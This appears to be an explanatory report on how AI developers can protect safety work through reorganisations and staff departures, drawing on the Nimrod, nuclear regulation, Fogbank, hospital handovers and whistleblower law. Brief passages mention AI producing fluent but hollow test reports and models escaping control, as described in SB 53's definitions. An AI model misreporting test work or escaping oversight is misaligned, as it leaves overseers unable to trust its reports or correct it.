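Another safeguard was the Role Office, a headquarters group that looked for trends in incidents across the RAF's bases and audited the bases from outside. In about 2005 the RAF sent some of its staff elsewhere, partly because two headquarters had to fit onto one site. Afterwards nobody at the Nimrods' base seemed to know what had happened to the office. One view was that it was now meant to be at the base but didn't really exist there, and another was that it survived within a smaller group at headquarters. Haddon-Cave couldn't establish that anyone was doing the audits or the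 trend analysis.

Haddon-Cave concluded that these organisational failures helped cause the loss of XV230. The team responsible for the Nimrod had to produce a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe to fly, but the document missed the risks that led to the fire. He found that two of the team's senior officers had given the safety case too little attention because they were busy delivering cuts and changes, though he still held them personally responsible.

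This is good evidence that the reorganisation distracted people from safety, but not that any one change was decisive. Haddon-Cave listed ten ways the ministry had weakened its safety system, but accepted that the effect of each was difficult to trace. The team was also supporting two wars with an old aircraft whose replacement was late.

*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's website, argues that the decline began before 1998. If so, Cowan's programme would explain less of it. The site is a weak source, but Haddon-Cave's evidence gives this claim some support. In July 1998 an RAF review team had already reported low staffing, declining experience and poor morale in the Nimrod force. At a meeting that September, officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

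### Licence Condition 36

Britain's civil nuclear industry has had to review organisational changes for safety since April 2000, when regulators introduced Licence Condition 36 after incidents at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The condition is part of the licence a company needs to run a nuclear site. *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the full text. The company must have enough staff and money to operate safely, and must control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". It must also document why each change is safe. ONR can order the company to halt a change, and the company then needs ONR's consent to continue.

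The Ministry of Defence introduced a similar requirement only in 2006, the year it lost XV230. Haddon-Cave thought that responsible leaders should have assessed such changes anyway. In 2003 the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, issued guidance on organisational change for companies with major hazards, including oil, gas and chemical plants. For these companies, there is no equivalent of the nuclear licence condition to enforce the guidance.

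ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) sets out what inspectors expect from a nuclear company. Its main steps would also suit an AI developer:

1. List the present duties. A nuclear company keeps a "baseline" of every post or role that could affect nuclear safety, even indirectly.
2. Map each duty to its new holder. The company compares the planned organisation with the baseline and consults the people affected, who may be the only ones who know what their work involves.
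3. Grade the change by the harm it could do if the company planned it badly or carried it out badly. Planned precautions don't count at this stage. Otherwise a manager could get a lower grade by promising to be careful.
4. Have someone independent and qualified challenge the grade. The most serious changes also need ONR's agreement. For the next category, the company must tell ONR at least 20 working days in advance.
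5. Phase the change in, with points at which it stops until someone confirms that the precautions are in place. If the possible harm is great, the company should keep the ability to reverse the change for a while.
6. Check the results during and after the change. Inspectors prefer early signs of trouble, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, to accident rates.

The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), the industry's own guide, also includes steps for finding and reducing weak points in the baseline. A duty that only one person can perform would be one such weak point.

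These steps would probably have exposed some of the problems in all three accidents. ONR wants companies to consider long-standing vacancies, like the one at Flixborough. Its rules also cover work at corporate headquarters and other off-site locations, so a company couldn't ignore a move like Longford's. ONR warns against "salami slicing", in which a company divides a major change into small ones and assesses them separately, as Cowan proposed to do. A company doesn't normally have to review replacing one person with another in the same job, but it does have to review several replacements in the same area, and changes to the board that may affect safety.

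None of this shows how many accidents Licence Condition 36 has prevented. A review can also easily become a paperwork exercise. Auditors approved the Nimrod team's safety management in February 2004 and again in September 2005, despite the flaws in its safety case. ONR tells its inspectors to confirm that the people named on an organisation chart can actually do their jobs.

It is unclear whether any AI law or company framework requires a comparable review. The EU documentation rules discussed earlier cover how a company designs, trains and evaluates a model, so a company could apparently meet them without checking who inherits a safety duty. When OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team, it told TNW who led the work but not whether anyone had reviewed the new arrangement beforehand. Developers can still follow the six steps voluntarily.

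### Mapping the invented team's duties

The invented company plans to move its five remaining testers on Monday 1 February 2027, just after the lead biology tester leaves. The company should review the two transfers and the resignation as a single change, because together they break up the only group that sees both the biology and cyber results. The personnel department might treat each of them as routine.

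A reviewer asks the six testers what they do, including anything that isn't in their job descriptions. She then asks the two new managers, separately, which duties they expect to take on. In a joint meeting, each might hear the other sound confident and say nothing. She finds eight duties:

| Duty | Holder now | Holder from 1 February | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the biology test on each new model | Lead biology tester and two colleagues | The two colleagues, in the research group | They have never run the whole test without her. |
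| Delay a release if a model scores at least 60% on that test | Lead biology tester | Research group manager | The company's release rules give this power only to the present team. |
| Keep the 100 unseen biology questions offline | Lead biology tester | One of her two colleagues | None |
| Reopen the warning about the 40 leaked questions if the evidence changes | Lead biology tester | Research group manager | The manager has the record but hasn't accepted the duty. |
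| Get an answer to the warning about users who make many attempts | Lead biology tester | Nobody | The duty has no holder. |
| Run the cyber tests on each new model | Three cyber testers | The same three, in the security department | Their new manager can move them to urgent security work. |
| Repeat the cyber tests on the final version before release | Three cyber testers | The same three | The vice-president's promise is unwritten, and the new manager hasn't heard of it. |
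| Confirm that both sets of results are in before a release | The whole team, at its weekly meeting | The security manager names the research manager, who names the security manager. | Each thinks the other has the duty. |

The two managers' mistake in the last row is understandable. The research manager knows the security department signs off releases, and assumes this includes checking for test results. The security manager has seen the biology test's decision record, which describes delaying a release, and assumes the research group handles such delays. The testers never wrote this duty down because they did it together at the end of a meeting.

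Suppose the next model scores 45% on the biology test while the cyber tests are still running. The research group reports an acceptable result, and the security manager takes this to mean all testing is finished. The company could then release the model without knowing whether it can break into computer networks, even though nobody decided to skip the cyber tests.

This possibility puts the reorganisation in the highest grade, even though some of the duties matter less. If someone mishandles the unseen questions, for example, the company will probably have time to notice and write new ones. Conversations between the managers before a release are a precaution, so they belong in the plan for the move and shouldn't lower the grade, even if the managers say they would obviously happen.

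The reviewer shouldn't work for either manager or for the vice-president who ordered the reorganisation. Before anyone moves, she asks the vice-president to do four things:

- Choose one person to confirm that all the results are in, and give that person the power to stop a release.
- Change the release rules so that the research group manager can delay a release when a model reaches 60%.
- Put the promise about repeating the cyber tests in writing, and reserve the testers' time for it.
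- Choose someone to pursue the unanswered warning.

She also asks the research manager to accept in writing the duty to watch for events that would reopen the warning about leaked questions.

The company can phase in every move except the lead tester's departure. The cyber testers could move on 1 February if the vice-president has made the four changes by then. The two biology testers could stay where they are until they have run the whole test on an older model without the lead tester's help. If they can't do it, the company should postpone their move and, if possible, pay her to come back for a few days.

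Three months later, the reviewer could check how much of the cyber testers' time has gone to other security work, how long each test result took and how many warnings are overdue for a reply. She should also ask both managers again, separately, who confirms the results. If they give different names, the company should settle who does before its next release, even if every test so far has gone well.

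A review on this scale might take one person three or four days, plus an hour or two from each person she interviews. That is a small amount of time to spend on a change that could let a dangerous model through, but a company that reorganises every few months can't spend it on every new reporting line. Grading changes lets most small ones through with a short entry in a register. Someone should still read the whole register from time to time, because small changes can add up to a large one.

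### Central or embedded teams?

The review can make the move safer, but the company also has to decide whether splitting up a central team is a good idea. Testers embedded in other departments work alongside the engineers. The cyber testers would work with the people who repair security weaknesses, and might learn about a risky design before it was finished. In its article on OpenAI's Preparedness team, TNW mentioned another advantage of splitting up a central department, which can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them.

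Longford gives this argument some support. Esso's engineers kept their jobs and expertise when they moved to a central office, but they no longer worked beside the people running the plant.

The Nimrod case supports keeping some central control. The Ministry of Defence moved from departments organised by specialism to about 100 project teams, most of which looked after particular kinds of equipment. Haddon-Cave argued that project teams naturally concentrate on deadlines and budgets, so an organisation that adopts them needs stronger outside checks on safety, but the ministry weakened its checks.

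George Baber led the Nimrod team and was responsible for delivering its work on time and within budget. The ministry also let him act as the team's project engineer, whose job was to insist on safety. A senior official told the review that project engineers were "lonely". Between 2002 and 2005 Baber's immediate superiors included a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, who couldn't realistically second-guess his engineering decisions.

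An embedded AI tester could be in a similar position. If her manager's main task is to launch a product in March, she may find it hard to insist on a two-week delay in February. She may also see only part of the danger. If a model scored slightly below the alarm threshold in both biology and cyber, only someone with both results would notice that it was close to both limits. A central team also makes it clearer who is responsible for deciding to stop. TNW pointed out that regulators, reporters and staff can hold a named team to account for that decision.

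Centralising work doesn't guarantee expertise. After a seal that didn't meet its specification reached the Nimrod fleet, Haddon-Cave questioned whether a central team for medical and general stores should be buying specialist aircraft parts.

It is probably best to embed testers among the engineers and also have a small central group that sees all the results, keeps the duty map and can stop a release. The RAF had something like this in the 1990s. Separate groups managed each type of aircraft or equipment, while a central audit team of five officers visited them, examined their decisions and reported directly to the senior officer who had delegated responsibility for safety. Haddon-Cave considered this period a high point, though he relied partly on the memories of people who had worked in the system and missed it.

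For the invented company, the central group could be just one person and a deputy, as long as neither reports to anyone responsible for launching products. They should sit in on some of the tests. Otherwise they will know that a model scored 58% but not that the testers had trouble getting it to try.

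## Finding who holds unique knowledge and handing it over

In 2000 the US government planned to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched Trident missiles. The warhead contains a secret material, code-named Fogbank, which a plant in Tennessee had made in the 1980s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that by 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had lost the knowledge of how to make it. The agency had few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The factory was also gone, except for a small pilot plant.

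NNSA knew this and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to practise in the pilot plant until a new factory opened in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. But the factory opened about a year late, and NNSA cut back the practice runs to fund work on other warheads. It also considered but rejected an easier substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA's own review of another warhead programme described that assumption as often wrong.

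In March 2007 NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready while it waited. GAO mainly blamed how the programme was managed, since opening the factory on time would have given the staff another year to relearn the process. Losing the knowledge created the risk, but NNSA had recognised it seven years earlier and failed to carry out its plan.

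NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything, saying it "did not lose the recipe", but admitted that retirements made the work harder (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a 2009 article from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, reporting that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. The two accounts are therefore closer than they sound, because some sort of recipe had survived but following it didn't produce usable Fogbank.

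The new factory had made the material too pure. The old process had left in an impurity that the warhead needed, though nobody in the 1980s had known that it mattered. Once the new team understood this, it changed the process to put the impurity back. An exit interview with the original staff could not have helped, because this was what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge. Comparing a batch made by the old method with one made by the new method might have exposed the problem much sooner.

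A safety team can make that comparison with little work. Suppose that someone who inherits the biology test corrects a spelling mistake repeated in its prompts, and the latest model's score falls from 54% to 46%. Perhaps the mistake had made the model less likely to recognise a dangerous question and refuse it. She will notice that the correction lowered the score only if she runs both versions of the test on the same model before deleting the old one.

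### The limits of documents

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that documents can't preserve everything a weapons designer knows. They pointed out that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had given its scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Those scientists still took until 1949 to copy it, longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The delay is fairly weak evidence about know-how, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors in a country wrecked by war.

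Their interviews with American designers are more convincing. Computer programs predicted only roughly how a weapon would behave, so the designers had to judge whether a small design change mattered. They had learned to do this by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how their predictions fared in tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, later engineers would partly have to reinvent the bomb. They didn't think this would be impossible, and the Fogbank team eventually succeeded. The laboratories still take the danger seriously, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares knowledge.

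If some of an expert's knowledge can pass only from person to person, the company has to find that expert before she leaves. It also has to choose which experts to focus on, because nobody can spend weeks working alongside every employee who might leave.

### Scoring the risk

In the late 1990s, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US public power company, expected to lose 30 to 40% of its workforce within five years, mostly to retirement. In 2002, its nuclear division adopted a process for retaining knowledge. *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006) reports that about 35% of the division's staff had retired over the previous six years.

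TVA gives each employee two scores from 1 to 5, one for how soon the person will leave and one for how critical the post is, and multiplies them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends almost the same method to nuclear organisations everywhere. The table condenses the scales in IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*:

| Score | Expected departure | What the post requires |
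|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge, with no replacement ready. Learning it takes three to five years. |
| 4 | Third year | Critical knowledge that a few others share or that some documents cover. Two to four years. |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important knowledge that documents cover or colleagues on site share. One to two years. |
| 2 | Fifth year | Knowledge that clear, current procedures cover. Less than a year. |
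| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common knowledge that new recruits already have |

A total of 20 to 25 calls for immediate action, including a plan to retain the person's knowledge. At 16 to 19, the manager should plan how and when to replace the person. Planning is less urgent at lower totals.

Multiplying the scores can give very different risks the same result. An irreplaceable shift supervisor who will retire in seven years scores 1 × 5 = 5, and so does a clerk with common skills who leaves next month. IAEA deals with this by recommending a plan for anyone whose post scores 5, however distant the departure, since people also get promoted or resign unexpectedly. At an AI company, this exception matters more than the multiplied score. About 80% of TVA staff answer when asked when they plan to retire, but an AI researcher thinking of joining a rival probably won't tell her employer.

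Managers also tend to give their best performers high scores for unique knowledge, so the IAEA wants the management team to review the scores together. The Tennessee Valley Authority's *Knowledge Retention* describes "Ron", a systems engineer whose expertise plant managers were afraid of losing. Two or three other engineers turned out to know each of his systems nearly as well.

The method has spread, and the South African power company Eskom uses the same two factors in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024). The evidence that it works is mostly testimony from organisations that use it. The Tennessee Valley Authority had assessed more than 2,000 positions but could offer only preliminary results. The IAEA suggests counting a programme as successful if staff complete more than 80% of the plans, but this wouldn't measure whether the successors learned anything.

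Here are the scores for the invented team before the lead biology tester leaves and the other five move:

| Person | Departure | Post | Total | Reason for the second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead biology tester | 5 | 5 | 25 | Nobody else has run the whole biology test alone, and much of what she knows is unwritten. |
| First cyber tester | 5 | 4 | 20 | One of two people who know where the notes on failed cyber tests are |
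| Second cyber tester | 5 | 4 | 20 | The other one |
| Third cyber tester | 5 | 3 | 15 | Two colleagues can do the same work. |
| Biology tester who keeps the unseen questions | 5 | 3 | 15 | The lead tester can still do everything she does. |
| Other biology tester | 5 | 3 | 15 | The same |

Everyone gets 5 for departure because the IAEA counts a transfer as a loss to the team. Its scale measures years until departure, so it can't distinguish someone who leaves the company from someone who transfers to another team. The company should debrief the lead tester first, because she is the only one leaving the company and it can't simply ask her again in February.

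The two cyber testers come next, but they don't need long interviews, because one of them can remove the main reason for their high scores by showing the third tester and the new manager where the folder is. A departure can leave one of the remaining people as the only expert, so the biology tester who keeps the unseen questions needs a new score on 1 February, when nobody else will be able to do some of her work.

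### Counting the people a project can't lose

Managers' scores are opinions, but software researchers have looked for a measure they can calculate. One such measure is the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would leave a project without anyone who understands it. It is named for the possibility that a truck might hit them.

Guilherme Avelino and his co-authors estimated it from the history of changes to a program's files in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). Their method works as follows:

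1. For each file, give every programmer a score of 3.293, plus 1.098 for having created the file, plus 0.164 for each change she has made, minus 0.321 × ln(1 + the number of changes by other people).
2. Count her as an author of the file if she scores at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score.
3. Remove the programmer who is an author of the most files.
4. Keep removing people in this way until more than half of the files have no author left. The number removed is the truck factor.

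Suppose the lead biology tester created a file and then changed it ten times, while a colleague changed it four times. The lead scores 5.51 and the colleague scores 3.18, which is too low to count as an author. If the colleague had made twelve changes, she would have scored 4.49 against the lead's 5.21, and both would count as authors.

Avelino and his co-authors applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. In 65% of them, the truck factor was only 1 or 2. They asked developers from 67 of the projects whether the results were right. In 84% of the valid answers, developers at least partly agreed that the method had found the main authors, but in only 53% did they at least partly accept the truck factor. Finding a program's main authors is evidently easier than predicting whether it could survive without them.

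In a 2016 study of Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecoms company Avaya, Peter Rigby and his co-authors ran simulations suggesting that simple truck factors exaggerate how much a project could lose. But some losses in the projects' own histories were more than three times the expected size, and simulations based on those histories produced some more than five times the expected size. When the researchers predicted who would take over a departing programmer's files, they were right 34 to 48% of the time. Having successors reduced the expected loss by up to 15%.

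A truck factor calculated for a whole team can hide a weakness in one part of its work. Suppose the biology and cyber tests each have ten parts. The biology lead understands all ten parts of her test, but her two colleagues together understand only four. All three cyber testers understand nine parts of theirs, and two of them also know the tenth, the folder of failed versions. The team's truck factor is 4, because the company would have to lose four people before more than half of the twenty parts had nobody who understood them. The biology test alone has a truck factor of 1, because losing the lead would leave six of its ten parts with nobody who understood them.

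Change histories are also becoming a worse guide to who understands a program, because AI now writes much of the code. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, mentions Anthropic's report that AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The person whose name is on a change may never have read it closely. It is probably better to ask each tester which parts she could repair without help, then check a few of the answers.

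### A model of knowledge loss

Chua and Ajila, whose simulation of "knowledge capital" came up earlier, treat departures as random shocks. Expertise grows at a steady rate, fades gradually and drops suddenly when someone leaves. Their equation for documents, leaving out shocks such as the loss of a system, is:

dS/dt = βH − γS

Here S is the value of the documents, H is the staff's expertise, β is how quickly experts turn what they know into documents, and γ is how quickly documents go out of date. If all the experts leave, H falls to zero and the documents can only lose value. With an invented γ of 0.2 a year, they would lose half their value in about three and a half years. A company can't rely on a handover file for long unless somebody understands it well enough to keep it current.

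In the simulation, measures to spread expertise, such as mentoring and pair programming, raised knowledge capital by 27.8% on their own. Measures to preserve records raised it by about 11%. Spreading expertise may well deserve priority, but this result follows partly from the model's assumptions, since expertise counts directly towards the total and also produces the documents. Chua and Ajila chose plausible parameter values rather than estimating them from data.

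They also assume that departures happen independently of each other, which poorly describes AI safety teams. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, both leaders left and the other members scattered. In the simulation, a project that took no precautions was in a knowledge crisis after ten years in only 32 of 5,000 runs (0.64%). A model that let colleagues leave together would probably give a higher figure.

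### What hospitals learned about handovers

The best evidence that a structured handover prevents harm comes from medicine. When doctors hand over their patients at the end of a shift, the next doctor can miss something important. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) reports a test of a programme called I-PASS at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The name stands for what each handover should cover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

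The hospitals trained their junior doctors to use I-PASS in speech and in writing, and senior doctors watched them and gave feedback. The researchers compared the six months before the change with the six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 incidents per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient, nearly the same as before.

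The study had no control hospitals, so other improvements over the same period could explain part of the fall. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the patients hadn't simply become easier to treat. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also combined the checklist with training, observation and a publicity campaign, so a company that copies only the checklist can't count on the same results.

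I-PASS is better evidence for handing over warnings and unfinished tasks in a fixed format than for passing on skill. Doctors ending a shift and testers leaving a job both leave unfinished work, and whoever takes over needs to know what to do if things get worse. But the doctors on the next shift have had much the same training, and they can usually ask the previous doctor a question the next day. A departing tester hands over years of experience once and may then go to work for a competitor.

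For example, the lead biology tester could use the format to hand the warning about leaked questions to the manager of the research group:

- **Severity:** High. The next model's score may be misleading.
- **Summary:** A public website has carried 40 of the test's 200 questions since October. The company agreed to remove exact copies from the training data but not reworded ones.
- **Actions:** Report the next model's score on those 40 questions separately.
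- **Contingency:** If the model does at least 17 points better on the 40 than on the other 160, reopen the warning and don't use the overall score to clear a release.
- **Synthesis:** The manager explains all this back to her in his own words.

The last step would show the lead tester if a manager wrongly thinks the company has removed every copy. If she had only emailed him the warning record, she might never have found out.

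### Debriefing the lead tester

Skill takes longer to hand over, and the company first has to find out which skills matter. TVA interviews employees using a questionnaire with general questions, questions about tasks and facts, and questions about patterns, such as which sounds or readings seem to signal a fault but are routine. Ed Boyles, who taught the method to nuclear managers, reproduced the questionnaire in his slides. One general question is what employees would tell their replacements if they "only had one day left" (Boyles 2006, in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations*). Employees list what they know before explaining any of it, and they don't rewrite lists that already exist elsewhere.

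TVA designed these questions mainly for people who run and repair equipment. A safety team should add some that draw out doubts and rejected options:

- Which of your reported results would you least like anyone to rely on?
- What did you try and abandon, and what would make you try it again?
- When do you stop believing a low score?
- What do you do during a test that isn't in the instructions?
- Which decision did you disagree with, and what happened to your objection?
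- Whom do you ask when you get stuck, and what have you promised them?

Someone other than her manager should ask these questions, since the manager may be the reason for some of her doubts. The IAEA suggests a trained interviewer. Her successor should join for the technical questions, because he will ask about things she finds too obvious to mention. The company has chosen the biology tester who doesn't keep the unseen questions, so that one person won't hold both duties.

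The interview may produce dozens of items. TVA narrows them down by giving each one a 1, 3 or 5 for its importance, its rarity and the difficulty of recovering it, and multiplying the three numbers. Some of the lead tester's items might look like this:

| What she knows | Importance | Rarity | Difficulty | Score | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a low score means that the tester should keep trying | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 | Work on a test together. |
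| How to write new questions as hard as the old ones | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 | Her colleagues write twenty and she corrects them. |
| What the team promised the virologist who checks its answers | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 | Write it down and introduce her successor. |
| Why the alarm goes off at 60% | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Nothing. The decision record explains it. |

Coaching someone, or removing the need for the knowledge, sometimes works better than writing a document. At the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), "Byron" could judge the corrosion inside a pipe by tapping it with a wrench and listening, so TVA had him coach several colleagues and filmed him at work. "Donna", who prepared important annual reports, already had detailed files and only needed to explain them to her successor. TVA also recommends engineering some problems away. If only one person can repair an ancient machine, it may be easier to replace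 the machine than to find someone else who can repair it.

Some people won't want to share the knowledge that makes them valuable. Chua and Ajila point out that companies often reward the one programmer who can fix a failure at three in the morning, which discourages that programmer from teaching anyone else. They recommend that at least three people understand every critical part of a system, and that performance reviews give credit for teaching. Such incentives come too late for someone who has already resigned, but the company can still pay her properly for the time she spends on the handover and excuse her from other work.

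### Working together, then alone

The lead tester's last four weeks at work begin on 4 January. She and her successor could spend the first two doing expert prompting on the latest model. He should do much of the typing, because he will learn more from having her correct him than from watching. She should say aloud why she abandons one approach and persists with another, and he should write down anything that surprises him. The Glasgow physicists learned to measure their sapphire in much the same way.

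From 18 January he works alone on the older model whose score rose from 62% to 77% with the team's expert prompting. He has eight working days and may use the written instructions but not ask her for help. Knowing the target score makes this easier than testing a new model.

Suppose he gets the model to 68% and concludes that it can do no better. On 28 January they review his attempts together, and she sees that he gave up on a promising approach after four failures. She would have tried thirty variations. He can add this advice to the instructions and practise it on her last day. The company also learns that, for now, a low score from the new team is less reassuring than one from the old team. If she had sat beside him throughout, she would probably have told him to keep going, and nobody would have noticed that he gives up too early.

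Unaided work can still involve AI. He should use whatever tools testers normally use, but he should be able to explain the choices he made with them. Rohde warns of "capability masking", in which plausible AI output makes an organisation appear to have a skill that its people have lost. The argument is conceptual, and some of its evidence concerns much weaker AI tools from early 2025. The risk is still real for a safety test, because an AI model could write a fluent report on a test that never drew out the tested model's abilities.

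This plan takes up nearly all of the lead tester's time in her last month, and most of her successor's. Her manager will be tempted to have her finish another test for the next launch instead, but then fewer people at the company would be able to interpret the result.

### When someone leaves the same day

Staff can't hand over what they know if the company dismisses them and cuts off their access the same afternoon. OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff in October 2026 showed that safety teams can't assume they will get notice. Teams therefore have to do most of the useful preparation while nobody expects to leave.

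Twice a year, everyone whose post scores 5 could answer TVA's question about having one day left and store the answer where a colleague can find it. This might take an hour each time. At least two people should have access to every test, folder and outside contact. A second person should also follow each open warning, so that someone is still waiting for a reply if the first person is dismissed.

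On the day someone leaves, the company can block her access, but it should keep all her email, notes, unfinished drafts and test results, and stop the IT department from wiping her laptop. Her manager should name someone that day to take over each of her duties. If the manager was in a dispute with her, someone else should take charge of her safety warnings.

The company can then offer to pay her for a debriefing with a neutral interviewer. She should be free to refuse, and her severance pay shouldn't depend on whether she agrees. Having just lost her job, she may not feel like helping, but she may still care what happens to the work. Boyles also lists the supervisor and the colleagues who have helped with a job as sources of information about it. They can reconstruct many of her tasks, though probably not her private doubts.

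Until someone else has reproduced one of her old results, the company shouldn't use a low score on her test to justify releasing a model. If this delays a launch, the managers who want to launch will have a strong reason to find and train a successor.

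## What departing staff may say, and to whom

A handover passes on knowledge within a company. If the company never answers the lead biology tester's warning about users who make many attempts, she may also want to tell someone outside, such as a regulator. Whether she is free to do so depends partly on the exit agreement the company's lawyers have sent her.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a financial stake in the company. Equity vests over several years, which means that the employee has earned it, and people normally expect to keep vested equity when they leave. On 17 May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose theirs. The arrangement worked roughly like this:

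1. A departing employee received a release, a contract in which she gave up legal claims against OpenAI.
2. The release included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. It also forbade her to reveal that the agreement existed.
3. If she refused to sign, or signed and later criticised the company, OpenAI could cancel her vested equity.
4. OpenAI could also shut her out of the occasional sales in which staff turned their equity into cash.

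In two cases that Piper reviewed, the employee had only seven days to sign.

Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), he was risking nearly $2 million. The day after Piper's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may not have noticed the clause when he signed, but he was still responsible for what he signed. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also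 promised not to disparage them.

A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Someone with $2 million at stake who sees a 10% chance of losing it by speaking faces an expected loss of $200,000. Because the agreement was secret, former staff couldn't openly discuss how serious the threat was. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed quiet had no concerns or was afraid to voice them. Nobody has established how many people the agreements silenced.

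In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids anyone from obstructing such tips, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI said in response that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

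The SEC doesn't appear to have announced a result. Even a successful complaint would have helped safety staff only a little, because the rule protects reports about possible breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors. A tester whose only concern is that a model is dangerous would need other protection.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was one of them, and six others signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

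1. The company won't make or enforce an agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and won't punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff take concerns to the public as well as to those three recipients, provided that they protect trade secrets.
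4. It won't retaliate against current and former staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that people should not release secrets unnecessarily and should first try any adequate anonymous procedure. But they didn't define when a procedure has failed, so an employee whose warning the board carefully considered and rejected may sincerely believe that it did.

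A company could use a narrower test that counts a route as failed only if nobody gives a reasoned reply by the deadline. This would stop people from publishing secrets merely because they lost an argument. But it would also let a reckless board keep a real danger secret by writing a plausible reply, so staff would still need the right to go to a regulator.

### The law in December 2026

The signatories asked for voluntary promises. Since then, California and the European Union have given some AI staff legal protection, and the US Congress has considered a broader law.

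| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Explicitly covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | A bill |
| Former staff | The act doesn't mention them. | Yes | Yes |
| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lawful but dangerous acts | Yes, but only for some safety staff and very large dangers | Not in general | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
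| Reply to the whistleblower | Monthly updates from the largest developers | Acknowledgement in seven days and feedback usually within three months | No requirement |
| Going to the press | No explicit protection | Protected in limited cases | No explicit protection |

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reported that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet this definition, and that only OpenAI had the $500 million in annual revenue that triggers the act's strictest duties. More developers may meet both tests by now.

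Any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of the act. Violations include a materially misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, or a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. If a danger doesn't involve a violation, the act protects only "covered employees" who report it. Their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury. A court may have to decide whether this definition includes, for example, most of the security department or only part of the safety team.

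The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human would not qualify, however large. New York, by contrast, protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person.

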